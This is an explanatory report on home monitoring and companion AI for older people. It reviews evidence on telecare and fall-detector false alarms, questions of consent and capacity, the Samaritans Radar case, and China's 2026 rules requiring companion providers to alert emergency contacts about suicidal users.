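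*The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well-being* followed the carers of participants in the ATTILA trial for six months and found no significant difference in burden, anxiety or depression between the two packages. An Eastvale carer who checked on his mother through an app gave a possible reason. He said that seeing her move from room to room reassured him, and that he could "breathe easy, until I look at the app again". Another carer made fewer routine calls to check on a relative, but spent the time arranging the relative's housing, transport and medical appointments.

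Relatives often value monitoring, and some residents do too, but neither large English trial showed that it reliably keeps people out of hospital or a care home. A relative's relief is a real benefit, but it does not show that the person being monitored is better off. A provider that surveys only the families who receive its alerts could easily confuse the two.

### False alarms in real homes

A typical wearable fall detector uses an accelerometer, which reads about 1 g, the ordinary pull of gravity, when the wearer stands still. The reading dips as the body begins to fall, jumps on impact, and then indicates whether the person is lying down. If the readings cross certain thresholds in the right order, the device raises an alarm.

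Developers have mostly tested fall detectors on healthy young volunteers who fall on purpose, often onto mats. These volunteers expect the fall and know it won't hurt. Older people may hit a wall or a locker on the way down, or land on a sofa. They may also try to catch themselves, which changes how they move.

Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, tested 13 published fall-detection methods on recordings of 29 real falls. According to Broadley and colleagues, the methods had averaged 91% sensitivity and 99% specificity in their original tests with staged falls. On the real recordings, they averaged 57% and 83%. When Bagalà and colleagues applied them to one day of monitoring from three people who had fallen, the methods produced between 3 and 85 false alarms. Nearly all the falls came from people with a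 rare disease that severely affects balance, so the exact rates may not apply to other older people.

Smaller tests also showed a gap between young and old users. The detector in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* raised no false alarms in 28 hours with five young adults. With nine care-home residents, it raised ten in 214 hours, or about one a day, and detected the only fall. Bagalà and colleagues describe another detector that raised 42 false alarms in 833 hours of monitoring older people, none of whom fell.

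An average person over 65 falls about once every three years, according to the estimate that Bagalà and colleagues use. A system that gave one false alarm a day would therefore give about 1,100 false alarms for every fall. Even for someone who fell every month, it would give about 30 per fall.

Better software reduces false alarms. *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* compared a machine-learning detector with a simple threshold in three people going about their normal lives. With both methods set to catch 90% of falls, false alarms fell from 357 a day to 4.6 for one person, and from between four and five a day to about one for the other two. Even 4.6 a day is too many for a daughter with a job to respond to. The participants were not chosen for their age.

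There is less evidence on depth cameras. Of the 22 studies of real falls that Broadley and colleagues reviewed, none had deployed an alarm that relied only on devices fixed in the home. Developers had mostly analysed the recordings later instead of issuing live alerts.

Inactivity and changes of routine are harder to score because there is often no single event to confirm. For *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place*, Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) installed sensors in the homes of 48 people on low incomes in the north-western United States, nearly all for six months. The system compared each person's movements with their own routine and sent alerts for things like restless nights, missed baths or 48 hours without using the front door. It generated 4,719 alerts, nearly four per home per week, and 93% of them required no action.

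Those 93% of alerts may still have been accurate, since a person can sleep badly without needing help. But the system led to only 72 interventions, most commonly advice such as to rest, drink more water or take medicines as prescribed. In a few cases a nurse recommended urgent care.

Residents answered fewer than 10% of alerts, and the relatives or friends they had named answered about 8%. The rest passed to community health workers and nurses, who dealt with 78% of all alerts, mostly more than five hours after the alerts were sent. Staff worked only on weekdays, so an alert sent on Friday night waited until Monday morning. The researchers had told participants that the system was not for emergencies.

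Some residents thought the sensors had misread them. One ignored the alerts for this reason, another complained of alerts that "were not relevant to me", and a third wanted the messages to her support person to stop, writing "I don't want to alarm her!" A fourth, however, had recently had symptoms but wrongly concluded that she was well because no alert came.

Designers can reduce the number of alerts by waiting. Fritz and colleagues merged alerts that overlapped and suppressed repeats of the same type within a week. In the Australian trial, care providers got in touch only after a resident's routine had looked unusual for two consecutive days. Such a delay makes sense for detecting slow decline, but it would be useless for someone who has fallen and can't get up.

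### Unplugging, hiding and putting up with it

In the American study, 63 people signed up and 15 withdrew, all but one of them before the sensors were installed. Some objected to the loss of privacy. Seven gave up after internet companies asked them intrusive personal and financial questions when they applied for the free connection the system needed. This suggests that some apparent resistance to monitoring is a reaction to the paperwork. The researchers then added mobile hotspots to the equipment.

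In England, residents or others in the home sometimes unplugged the hub or took sensors down, and relatives or technicians had to put them back. Wherton and colleagues do not report how often this happened or how many residents meant it as a protest. Some people refused the equipment. Others were sure the sensors were cameras, but most people accepted them after installers explained that they were not. One family told a grandmother with dementia that the sensors were "alarms for the property", which raises questions about consent that go beyond the choice of device.

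Monitoring could also change what people felt free to do. A son in Eastvale saw on his app that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes. When he rang, she said she had wanted to see who was passing. He told her not to do it, though he also said, "She is lonely, that's the problem." The sensor reading was accurate, but it led him to pressure her to have less contact with her neighbours.

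Others thought staying at home was worth being watched. One man with rapidly worsening dementia refused all home care, and his family thought the sensors allowed him to go on living alone. An American participant saw a sensor light up at night and thought, "I'm not alone". In that study, 33 people rated their willingness to recommend the system at an average of 8.7 out of 10, but 15 others gave no rating, and those who had already withdrawn could not be asked.

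The English evidence has a similar weakness. Wherton and colleagues interviewed 16 family carers but only three residents, mainly because many residents lacked the capacity to consent. Most of what the study reports about living with sensors therefore comes from the people who received the data.

### Coarse sensors and closed doors

A motion sensor can show that somebody is in the kitchen without showing what they are doing there. This lack of detail made monitoring easier to accept, as the installers found when they explained that the sensors were not cameras. But the data can still be harmful. The English telecare trial offered sensors for bed-wetting, and a record of toilet visits can be more embarrassing than a photograph of someone reading the newspaper.

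Coarse data can also lead families to want more detail. Several families in England added video cameras because they could not make sense of the sensor graphs. They usually kept the cameras out of bedrooms and bathrooms. But a relative in Steelgate said that a woman with cameras in her home "would be mortified if she knew" what they could show. The family had told her about the cameras but did not think she had understood. A researcher writes in The Conversation that people who know about a camera may still feel humiliated when it records them crying or dancing, because they have not grasped that it is always recording.

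A fall detector that processes data on the device can raise an alarm without sending a continuous record of movement anywhere. Two of the working alarm systems in Broadley and colleagues' review stored only the times of alarms and discarded the raw data. The reviewers would rather keep the raw data because researchers can use it to improve later detectors. Heavily processing video also removes useful information, which makes it harder for staff to tell whether someone really fell.

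None of these studies compared otherwise identical systems with and without a privacy protection. The case for coarse sensors and camera-free bathrooms therefore rests on what residents and families accepted, and nobody has measured whether these limits make residents less safe, or by how much.

### Companions that report to carers

A companion such as ElliQ can combine this kind of monitoring with conversation. It can notify a caregiver if its user is not feeling well, according to Berlinger and colleagues. If the user wishes, it can also carry out health screenings for professionals. Its developers gave users some control over what others can ask of it. ElliQ promotes a wellness goal suggested by a caregiver only if the user agrees. But health professionals whom the user has connected can set some goals directly, such as instructions about medicines. The developers also want ElliQ to avoid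 mentioning medical details when a guest is in the room.

South Korea's devices are more openly part of a public welfare system. Hyodol's dolls pass some recordings to welfare workers. CareCall, from the internet company Naver, phones socially isolated people to chat about their health and daily life, and staff can monitor the calls. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (2023), by Jo, Epstein and colleagues, drew on focus groups and interviews with 34 users, staff and developers. It found that the calls helped with loneliness, gave staff a fuller picture of each person and reduced staff workload.

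A second study, *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (2024), examined the effect of letting CareCall remember earlier calls. Jo, Jeong and colleagues analysed 1,252 call logs and interviewed nine users. Memory made the chatbot seem more familiar and encouraged people to disclose more about their health, but it worked less well for chronic conditions and raised privacy concerns. Memory therefore made CareCall both a better companion and a more effective way for a public service to collect health information.

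One of the six lessons Berlinger and colleagues offer developers is that AI built to relieve loneliness is "different from surveillance devices", and that any health monitoring in a companion needs the user's permission. Part of the difference, they say, is that a companion should prompt its user to ring a friend and limit how much of the user's attention it takes up, whereas a surveillance device does nothing for the user's relationships.

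This is a sensible aim for designers, but actual products don't fall into two separate groups. ElliQ can suggest a phone call to a friend in the morning and notify a caregiver in the afternoon. The paper allows for some overlap when it describes a robot contributing to safety "without being merely a surveillance device". Permission is a better test than purpose because users can give it for each function separately, accepting medicine reminders, for example, but refusing messages to the family.

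The paper also can't show whether the separation works in practice, because it analyses guidance that the company wrote for its developers and includes no observations of the robot in people's homes. Berlinger and colleagues point out that long-term data on older people's use of AI tools does not yet exist. Nobody has run trials of companions like the English trials of telecare, and there is no good reason to assume that the results would be better.

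### Confiding in the monitor

A motion sensor records the same footsteps whether or not the resident trusts it, but much of a companion AI's information comes from what the user chooses to tell it. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard researcher quoted in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, thinks that people with dementia may talk to a companion AI with "less fear of irritation or judgment" than with a person. The same article suggests that AI could log their sleep, agitation and changes in language.

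Withdrawal is also harder to notice with a companion AI. When someone unplugs a monitoring hub, the supplier can see that it is offline. A user who has become guarded after an alert may keep chatting every night about the weather, and would still seem regular and cheerful to the provider.

Companion AI also differs from home sensors in the information it collects. A sensor can show that Ruth was awake at three in the morning, but Ruth might tell her companion AI that she was awake because she had quarrelled with her daughter, or was afraid of her. An automatic message to that daughter could put Ruth in danger, so designers of a system that handles confidences have to consider who will receive an alert as well as whether it is accurate.

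Unlike a motion sensor, a companion can ask questions. Fritz's participants were much more responsive to phone calls than to emails and texts, especially calls in their own language, and staff settled most alerts by asking a few questions about sleep, meals or going out. A companion could ask the same questions but might not get the same answers, because participants valued contact with a health worker or nurse above every other part of the system.

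Many lessons from telecare still apply. Real use by older people is the only convincing test of a detector, as the fall sensors showed. Someone also has to be available to respond. In Fritz's study, staff made 1,060 contacts to look after 48 people. A provider that sends alerts without paying for that work is relying on relatives, who may not answer. Users need to know that the absence of an alert does not mean they are well. They also need to know who is monitoring them, since some of the people who withdrew from the American study were unsure whether it was a human or a machine.

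Companion providers should also expect others to find new uses for their data. English councils installed sensors for safety and assessment, then used them to settle disputes over paid care and check on care workers. ElliQ already estimates from conversation how well a user copes with cooking and shopping. If a care service relied on that estimate, Ruth could lose her help with supper because she boasted to her companion about making her own lunch.

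## Who consents, and for how long

Someone who accepts a companion AI has not necessarily agreed to let it monitor their welfare. Ruth may have agreed to evening chats with one without realising that software scores what she says, or that her daughter may get a message about it. Her consent to monitoring is valid only if she knows what the system infers and who will hear about it, can refuse without losing something she needs, and can change her mind later.

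### What valid consent requires

Ruth learns very little from a promise to "look after your wellbeing". She needs to hear in ordinary words, for example, that the software scores her remarks for suicide risk or compares how she talks this month with how she talked in the spring. She also needs to know who would receive an alert, what it would contain and how often alerts are wrong. Few providers publish their error rates.

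Ruth can freely refuse monitoring only if she can still keep the companion. If a public programme gives her the device with alerts built in, she can refuse them only by giving up the companion. A law that requires users to register an emergency contact before they can use the service has the same effect. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact does better because it stays off until the user names someone.

Designing a way for users to withdraw consent is harder than adding an off switch. If the provider tells Ruth's daughter whenever Ruth pauses the alerts, Ruth may not dare to pause them. If it tells nobody, her daughter may assume that Ruth is well because no alerts arrive. Ruth and her daughter could agree at the start that the provider will tell her daughter only that the alerts are off, and not why.

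Clara Berridge, a social work researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues surveyed 825 American adults, whose average age was 64, for *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou et al., 2022). Of these, 57.9% were at least somewhat comfortable with their main supporter recording audio in their home to detect changes in brain health. But 94% thought it very or extremely important to be able to pause a device when they wanted privacy. Most also wanted occasional reminders of what it collects (76%) and wanted their supporter to check whether they had changed their minds (67%).

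Many people who agree to monitoring may therefore assume they will have controls that most products lack. The sample was 96% white, and most participants had a degree and were very confident with computers, so we can't tell from it how well these controls would work for someone who finds a settings menu confusing.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 the British charity Samaritans, best known for its telephone helpline, released a free Twitter plug-in that met none of these conditions. The plug-in, Samaritans Radar, searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "I hate myself". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

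Samaritans Radar searched people's tweets without their consent and without telling them. By the next day it was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to the campaign petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014). At first only organisations could ask Samaritans to leave their tweets out. The charity later let individuals opt out too, but they had to know about Radar and write in.

Samaritans argued that the tweets were public and that subscribers could have seen them anyway. Critics replied that few people notice a tweet sent at three in the morning, and that an email alert draws attention to it. Some people with mental health problems who used Twitter to talk to others who understood said they would have to censor themselves. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* quotes a former Samaritans volunteer who asked, "What if your stalker was a follower?" The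 stalker would have learned from an alert when the person was most vulnerable.

The charity suspended Radar on 7 November, after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015. It also deleted the data. In a letter reproduced in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. It pointed out that an alert from Samaritans carries more weight than the tweet itself, especially if the writer was not in distress. The regulator also quoted press reports suggesting that only 4% of alerts were genuine, but had not checked the figure. Most of Radar's testers were connected with the project, and many were keen for it to succeed.

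Radar ran too briefly to show whether it could have saved anyone, and the regulator knew of no complaint showing actual damage. But the objections are stronger for companion AI, because Ruth's conversations were never public. Samaritans also learned late that some of the people it hoped to protect saw the alerts as a threat. It might have found this out by asking them first.

### When the monitor seems like a friend

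Ruth may fully understand the company's terms when she consents to them during setup. Six months later, she may regard her companion as a friend and tell it about her marriage without thinking of those terms. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) cites research in which older people saw AI assistants as a way to get help with subjects they might not raise with family or doctors, such as sex, drug use and dementia.

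Some people lose track of what they are talking to. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (2023), Berridge, Zhou and colleagues reported that 69.3% of the 825 people in the same survey were uncomfortable with the idea that, if they had dementia, their main supporter might let them believe a companion was human. The figure was 73% among those aged 65 or over. Attachment can also leave people feeling misled by something they know is a machine. In the field study *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, 21% of older participants thought their robot was emotionally deceptive, and everyone in that group was moderately or strongly attached to it.

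If the companion asks in its usual warm voice, "Would you mind if I told your daughter when you're low?", Ruth may say yes because refusing a friend feels unkind. A person, or at least a plainly different voice, should ask instead. She should also be able to withdraw consent to the alerts and keep the same companion, including its memory of details like her grandchildren's names.

For *Not in the Café*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues at Brown University ran focus groups in early 2025 with 37 residents of an independent living facility, aged 70 to 94. The residents tried two voice companions, one for finding social events and one for planning meals, and discussed illustrated scenarios. In one scenario, a companion told a woman in front of her visiting family that she hadn't been to a community event for over a week. "It's sort of tattling on you," a resident said, adding that people had not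 moved there to report to their families.

The companion in that scenario had only spoken aloud in front of the wrong people and had sent no secret message. Residents were happier for it to mention good news, such as attendance at a yoga class. They would accept more forceful prompting if they had agreed to it beforehand or had a medical need. One would accept a suggestion to go to yoga only if it was based on knowledge that the user had been going for the past five weeks, so some of the tact residents wanted would require the companion to keep a record. The scenarios were about outings and cake, and the residents might have felt differently about an alert that someone was suicidal.

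In *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) analysed 2,909 Reddit posts from a single year and found similar resentment among users of romantic chatbots. The safety checks that many users found intrusive were age and identity checks, such as a request for a selfie or a passport. One user objected to handing over personal data "just to talk to imaginary characters". Others treated their chats like a diary, and one compared a companion's stored memories to "surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends".

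Leaving could be difficult too. One user still got notifications on most days from a chat they had cleared and archived. Another asked a companion to delete what it had saved about a traumatic experience, got little sympathy and closed the account. Azam and colleagues searched for posts about privacy, so they can't show how common these complaints are. They don't reject safety measures, and they didn't study checks for distress. Still, a check that seems reasonable to a regulator can feel like an intrusion on an intimate conversation, and a distress check would look at the conversation itself.

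### Other people who want the monitoring

Adult children are often the ones who suggest monitoring, and they don't always want what their parents want. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 women with an average age of 77. All of them lived alone and received Meals on Wheels, a service that delivers food to people who have difficulty leaving home. The researchers separately interviewed ten of the women's adult children. The table shows how many mothers and children in these ten pairs were open to each technology, now or in the future.

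| Technology | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors at home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed, it was the child who favoured monitoring. Both generations defined privacy in nearly the same way, as not feeling watched and living as one pleases, but they differed over whether monitoring would take it away. Three of the children were already considering a camera and thought it would not affect their mothers' privacy at all, while their mothers strongly opposed cameras.

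One mother worried about being seen taking forbidden food from the fridge. Most of the mothers had some concern about keeping romantic relationships private, and one who rejected the sensors told the interviewer afterwards that she was in love.

All ten children also thought their mothers would not understand what the devices did, but every mother explained each one correctly in her own words. Seven did not think it important that their mothers understand fully. Nine were confident that they could persuade their mothers to agree, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." If a provider accepts a daughter's assurance that her mother has agreed, it may be relying on consent obtained this way.

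The study was small, and its participants were mostly white and had not used the devices they were judging. Other families are more hesitant. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, many only children who lived far from their parents would put their parents' wishes first, though some saw little need for privacy between relatives. A man interviewed for *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* had put a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable when it showed her changing her clothes.

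Parents may also fear what their children will do with the information. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, older people worried that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving their homes. There is some support for that fear in the ATTILA trial, where more people with the full package of devices moved into care because of worries about their safety.

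A care home may want monitoring for its own reasons, such as covering the night with fewer staff or having a record if a family complains. In the University of Washington's *Older adults want more say in companion robots, AI and data collection* (2023), Berridge said that people receiving long-term care, at home or in residential facilities, have little meaningful say in what data others collect about them. A new resident who receives a consent form on the day she moves in is in a poor position to refuse.

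Berridge (2021) warns that insurers could use the same data to raise premiums or refuse cover if monitoring reveals that someone ignores medical advice or does something dangerous, though this is a possibility and not a documented practice. Public agencies want to control the cost of care, and in South Korea they also want to prevent lonely deaths. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, was the first outside payer in the country to cover passive monitoring at home. According to Berridge and Wetle, its managers expect families to disagree about monitoring and have struggled to decide when siding with the carer would be ethical.

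Ruth may share some of these aims. She may want to stay at home as much as the agency wants to avoid paying for a care home. But she should consent to each recipient separately, because agreeing to let her daughter know about a bad night does not mean agreeing to let an insurer know.

### Capacity, and what to do as it declines

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it has to be made. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice alone does not show that they lack it.

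Ruth might therefore be able to decide whether her daughter should hear about a fall, but not whether a company may train a model on her voice. She might be able to decide in the morning but not late at night, or lose the ability for a week because of an infection and then recover it. A diagnosis of dementia does not settle whether she can decide. *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age* (Berridge and Turner, 2024) calls it a widespread misperception that people with mild to moderate dementia cannot or do not want to take part in decisions about their care. A companion's estimate of her memory shouldn't settle the question either, because the system would then be deciding whether its user may switch it off.

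One way to handle cognitive decline is to ask for consent repeatedly, perhaps every month, and again whenever the system begins to infer something new. This suits a condition that fluctuates, and most people in the 2022 survey wanted someone to check whether they had changed their minds. But it fails when the user can't understand the question. The opinion piece *AI Robots are Coming for your Children* (2026) argues that informed consent becomes meaningless if people with dementia do not realise that they are talking to AI. Asking them more often doesn't help, and a provider could keep asking until they say yes. Refusals deserve more weight than agreement at this stage, since someone who can no longer explain what the device does may still make it clear that she wants it gone.

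Advance instructions let people decide while they still can. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, tested a web tool called Let's Talk Tech with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and their care partners, nearly all of them spouses. Each pair worked through the risks and benefits of location tracking, home sensors, web cameras and companion robots. The tool then recorded what the person with Alzheimer's wanted, under what conditions, and which alternatives they would prefer. They could edit the record later.

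*Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports that care partners knew significantly more about the person's preferences afterwards. *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up with 15 pairs and 32 clinicians, in which 30 of the clinicians wanted to receive their patients' records. Nobody has yet shown that families follow the instructions years later.

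People deciding in advance cannot easily imagine being monitored or having advanced dementia. Suppose Ruth writes at 81 that she never wants a machine listening to her, but at 86 she is visibly happy whenever it speaks. Following her instructions respects the values she held all her life, but it takes away something she now enjoys. The decision is easier if she agreed in advance and the device now frightens her, because a signature from five years ago is a poor reason to leave it on.

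With supported decisions, Ruth still makes the choice, but someone helps her understand it. The helper might use short sentences, show her a sample alert or arrange a week's trial. This could preserve her say for years. However, the helper is often the person who wants the alerts. Let's Talk Tech has the person with dementia discuss monitoring with the main care partner, who might be the one monitoring them. Most of the children in the Meals on Wheels study expected to get their way. Berridge (2024) reports that some carers avoid the conversation because it is difficult, especially if they expect to disagree. A friend or social worker who will not receive the alerts would be a safer helper. The Brown residents already relied on one another to explain new devices.

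A proxy decides for someone who can't decide even with support. Without one, people with advanced dementia would get either no monitoring or whatever the manufacturer chose. But proxies often misjudge what the other person values. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 pairs of people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers, in which the carers consistently underestimated how much the person cared about autonomy, control, family, safety and not being a burden. Families may therefore misjudge a relative's wish for protection as well as for freedom. A proxy who receives the alerts also has a conflict of interest.

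LaRubbio, Grba and Freed describe a study in which older people wanted an assistant to serve them for as long as possible and to share more with others if their health declined. Ruth could arrange this by writing instructions now, choosing a helper who will not receive the alerts, and naming a proxy to make only the decisions she can no longer make. A clinician who has met her should judge when she can no longer make them. Her proxy should then follow her instructions unless she is plainly unhappy with the result.

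### When protecting life can override a refusal

Suppose Ruth has refused all alerts, and one night she tells her companion that she will end her life before morning and has the means ready. The case for telling someone anyway is that death is permanent, while she can usually recover from an unwanted visit. Many suicidal crises pass, and severe distress can leave people unable to weigh a decision they would otherwise make differently. Once the crisis is over, Ruth may not want her refusal to have been followed.

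One objection to overriding a refusal is that adults may take risks with their own lives, as they do when they climb a ladder or skip a pill. One daughter in the Meals on Wheels study said that "everyone has the right to fail". Berridge and Wetle's participants also thought of privacy as necessary for independence and a sense of self, so it can't simply be given up for safety. And if people learn that providers ignore refusals when the subject is serious enough, some will stop mentioning serious subjects. An override could then lead to deaths that an honest conversation might have prevented.

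Samaritans used a version of the life-saving argument to defend Radar. UK data protection law then allowed some processing without consent to protect a person's "vital interests". But the regulator's guidance limited this to matters of life or death, such as giving a hospital the medical history of someone badly hurt in a road accident, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014). The post argued that an app with so many false positives was hard to defend on that ground.

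The argument for protecting life is stronger when danger is imminent. If Ruth has stated a plan for tonight, and confirmed it when the companion asked what she meant, the provider should contact someone who can reach her in time. It should tell that person only what they need to know, and avoid contacting anyone she has said she fears. This does not justify searching for such cases by scoring the conversations of everyone who has refused monitoring. As in the earlier illustration, most of the people a detector flagged would not be in danger.

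When decline is slow, there is time to ask the user. If Ruth's speech has changed over three months, the companion can tell her so and suggest that she see her doctor, provided she agreed to that kind of analysis. More than four in ten people in the 2022 survey were uncomfortable with audio monitoring for brain changes, so a provider can't assume agreement. If Ruth understands the warning and decides to do nothing, that is her choice. A proxy should step in only if she has lost the capacity to decide, or if others are at risk, for example if she keeps leaving the gas on in a block of flats.

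Ordinary sadness is not a reason to override Ruth's wishes. She may cry on her wedding anniversary, or say she is tired of being old, without wanting her daughter to know. She can choose to have such evenings reported, and some people who live alone might welcome a phone call afterwards. If she has said no, the companion can listen and ask whether she would like to ring someone.

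## Laws that require companions to detect distress

Since 15 July 2026, China has required companion providers to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide. This requirement would apply to Ruth even though she refused alerts. By September 2026, twelve US states had also passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require providers to detect suicidal statements, but the response they have in common is a referral to a crisis service, made within the chat.

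A law may require a provider to react when a user says, for example, that she wants to die. It may also require the provider to assess her emotional state by inferring her mood, or how dependent she has become, from what she says and does. A company that has promised not to infer emotion can more or less keep that promise if it only has to react to statements, but not if it has to assess emotional states.

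### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) includes a full translation. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide "continuous emotional interaction" to the public in China. They don't cover customer service bots, work assistants or educational tools unless these also provide such interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably don't reach providers based abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

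Under Article 12, providers must have users register and supply "necessary information such as users' age, guardians, or emergency contacts". Adults have no exemption. Because the article gives these only as examples, a provider might argue that an adult need not name anyone, but without a name on file it could not do what Article 13 requires. That article contains three duties:

1. Providers must promptly identify safety risks that users face, and respond to them.
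2. If they discover that a user has developed "extreme emotions", they must generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help.
3. If a user faces or has suffered a major loss of property, or clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or is in similar danger, they must offer help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

Suppose Ruth lived in Shanghai. "Ready to go" would not by itself be a clear expression of intent. If she also sounded frantic, the companion would have to comfort her and encourage her to seek help. If she said she was going to swallow all her tablets tonight, the provider would have to contact her daughter, assuming Ruth had named her as her emergency contact. It is sensible to respond only in the chat until a user makes a clear statement about suicide, given how often software misjudges emotion. But Article 13 makes no exception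 for a user who has refused alerts or who is afraid of her emergency contact, and the contact does not have to agree to the role.

What triggers the duty depends partly on the translation. In Geopolitechs' version, the user "clearly expresses an intention", which suggests words. In *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, the trigger is an extreme state that is clearly shown, which could include behaviour. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun interpret the required response less strictly. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write that providers should contact the guardian or emergency contact "where necessary", and describe the article as a minimum responsibility to identify risk and respond. Providers worried about false alarms would welcome that qualifier, but neither translation of Article 13 contains it.

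The rule on property could protect an older user who mentions that a caller has told her to move her savings. But the Measures do not define a "major" loss, and in cases of financial abuse the emergency contact may be the person taking the money.

Providers must identify risks "on the premise of protecting users' privacy rights and personal information". This makes privacy sound like a condition, but the Measures contain no rule for when it conflicts with detection. The phrase can hardly forbid processing conversations, since providers can't identify risks without doing so. It makes more sense as a limit on how they do this, including who may read a flagged chat and how much the emergency contact learns. Article 16 supports this reading because it requires encryption and access controls, and bars providers from giving interaction data to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or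 the person expressly consents. Under this reading, the provider could tell Ruth's daughter that her mother is in danger without sending her the transcript.

Article 15 covers older users but adds nothing on detecting distress. It requires providers to guide older people towards healthy use, warn them prominently about safety risks, answer their questions and requests for help promptly, and protect their legal rights. Article 6 encourages companies to expand companionship services for them. Neither article requires a provider to check that its detector works on older people. In the Chinese law journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding mental condition. That could help a depressed 40-year-old, who gets no special protection now, but it would also give providers a reason to find out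 which of their users are mentally ill.

Under Article 18, a provider that discovers signs of overdependence or addiction must conspicuously remind the user that an AI is producing the conversation. It must also draw the user's attention to the time after two hours of continuous use. The provider needs only a clock for the two-hour reminder, but to find overdependence it needs some history of use or an interpretation of what the user says. The Measures do not define the signs, and a widow who talks to her companion every midnight because her friends are asleep, like some of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed, could easily look addicted.

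Article 10 also requires providers to keep network logs "in accordance with law", but does not specify whether these include conversations or how long to keep them. Users can delete their chat history, but that may not remove every record of an alert. A provider must send the provincial regulator a security assessment when it launches a service, and again if it passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the service identifies users in extreme situations, how old its users are and how it protects older users. The Measures don't require anyone to publish it.

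Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, regulators must order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to $15,000). The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The suspension would deter a large company far more than the fine.

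### What the December draft would have required

The regulator had published a draft on 27 December 2025. The table compares it with the final Measures, using the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion and dependence | Providers assess both | Providers respond when they discover extreme emotions or signs of overdependence |
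| Explicit talk of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | The provider helps and contacts the guardian or emergency contact, with no human takeover |
| Contacts at registration | Minors and older users | Users in general |
| Danger to an older user's life, health or property | The provider notifies the emergency contact | No separate rule for older users |
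| Imitated relatives | Not allowed for older users | Not allowed for minors |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The draft explicitly required providers to "assess users' emotions and their degree of dependency". Without that requirement, a provider has more freedom in how it detects extreme emotion. It could rely on what users choose to say instead of scoring everyone's mood, but it probably can't avoid monitoring altogether. The duty to comfort a user begins only when the provider discovers extreme emotion, but Article 13 also requires it to identify safety risks promptly, so choosing not to look would be a poor defence.

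The rule on emergency contacts expanded to cover adults of every age. It replaced a special rule for older users, which had implied that old age alone calls for supervision.

Human takeover drew the sharpest criticism. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a second person suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The user might hear an unfamiliar voice and wonder how long that person had been listening. Takeover would also have required many operators. If users raised suicide as often as OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users do, a service with a million weekly users would have to interrupt more than 200 conversations a day, not counting false alarms.

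The argument for having a trained person take over the conversation is that they may ask better questions than the software and notice an answer that doesn't fit. Singer and Sheehan call the instinct behind takeover understandable. A provider could keep most of the benefit by asking Ruth whether she would like to speak to a person. The final Measures neither require nor forbid this.

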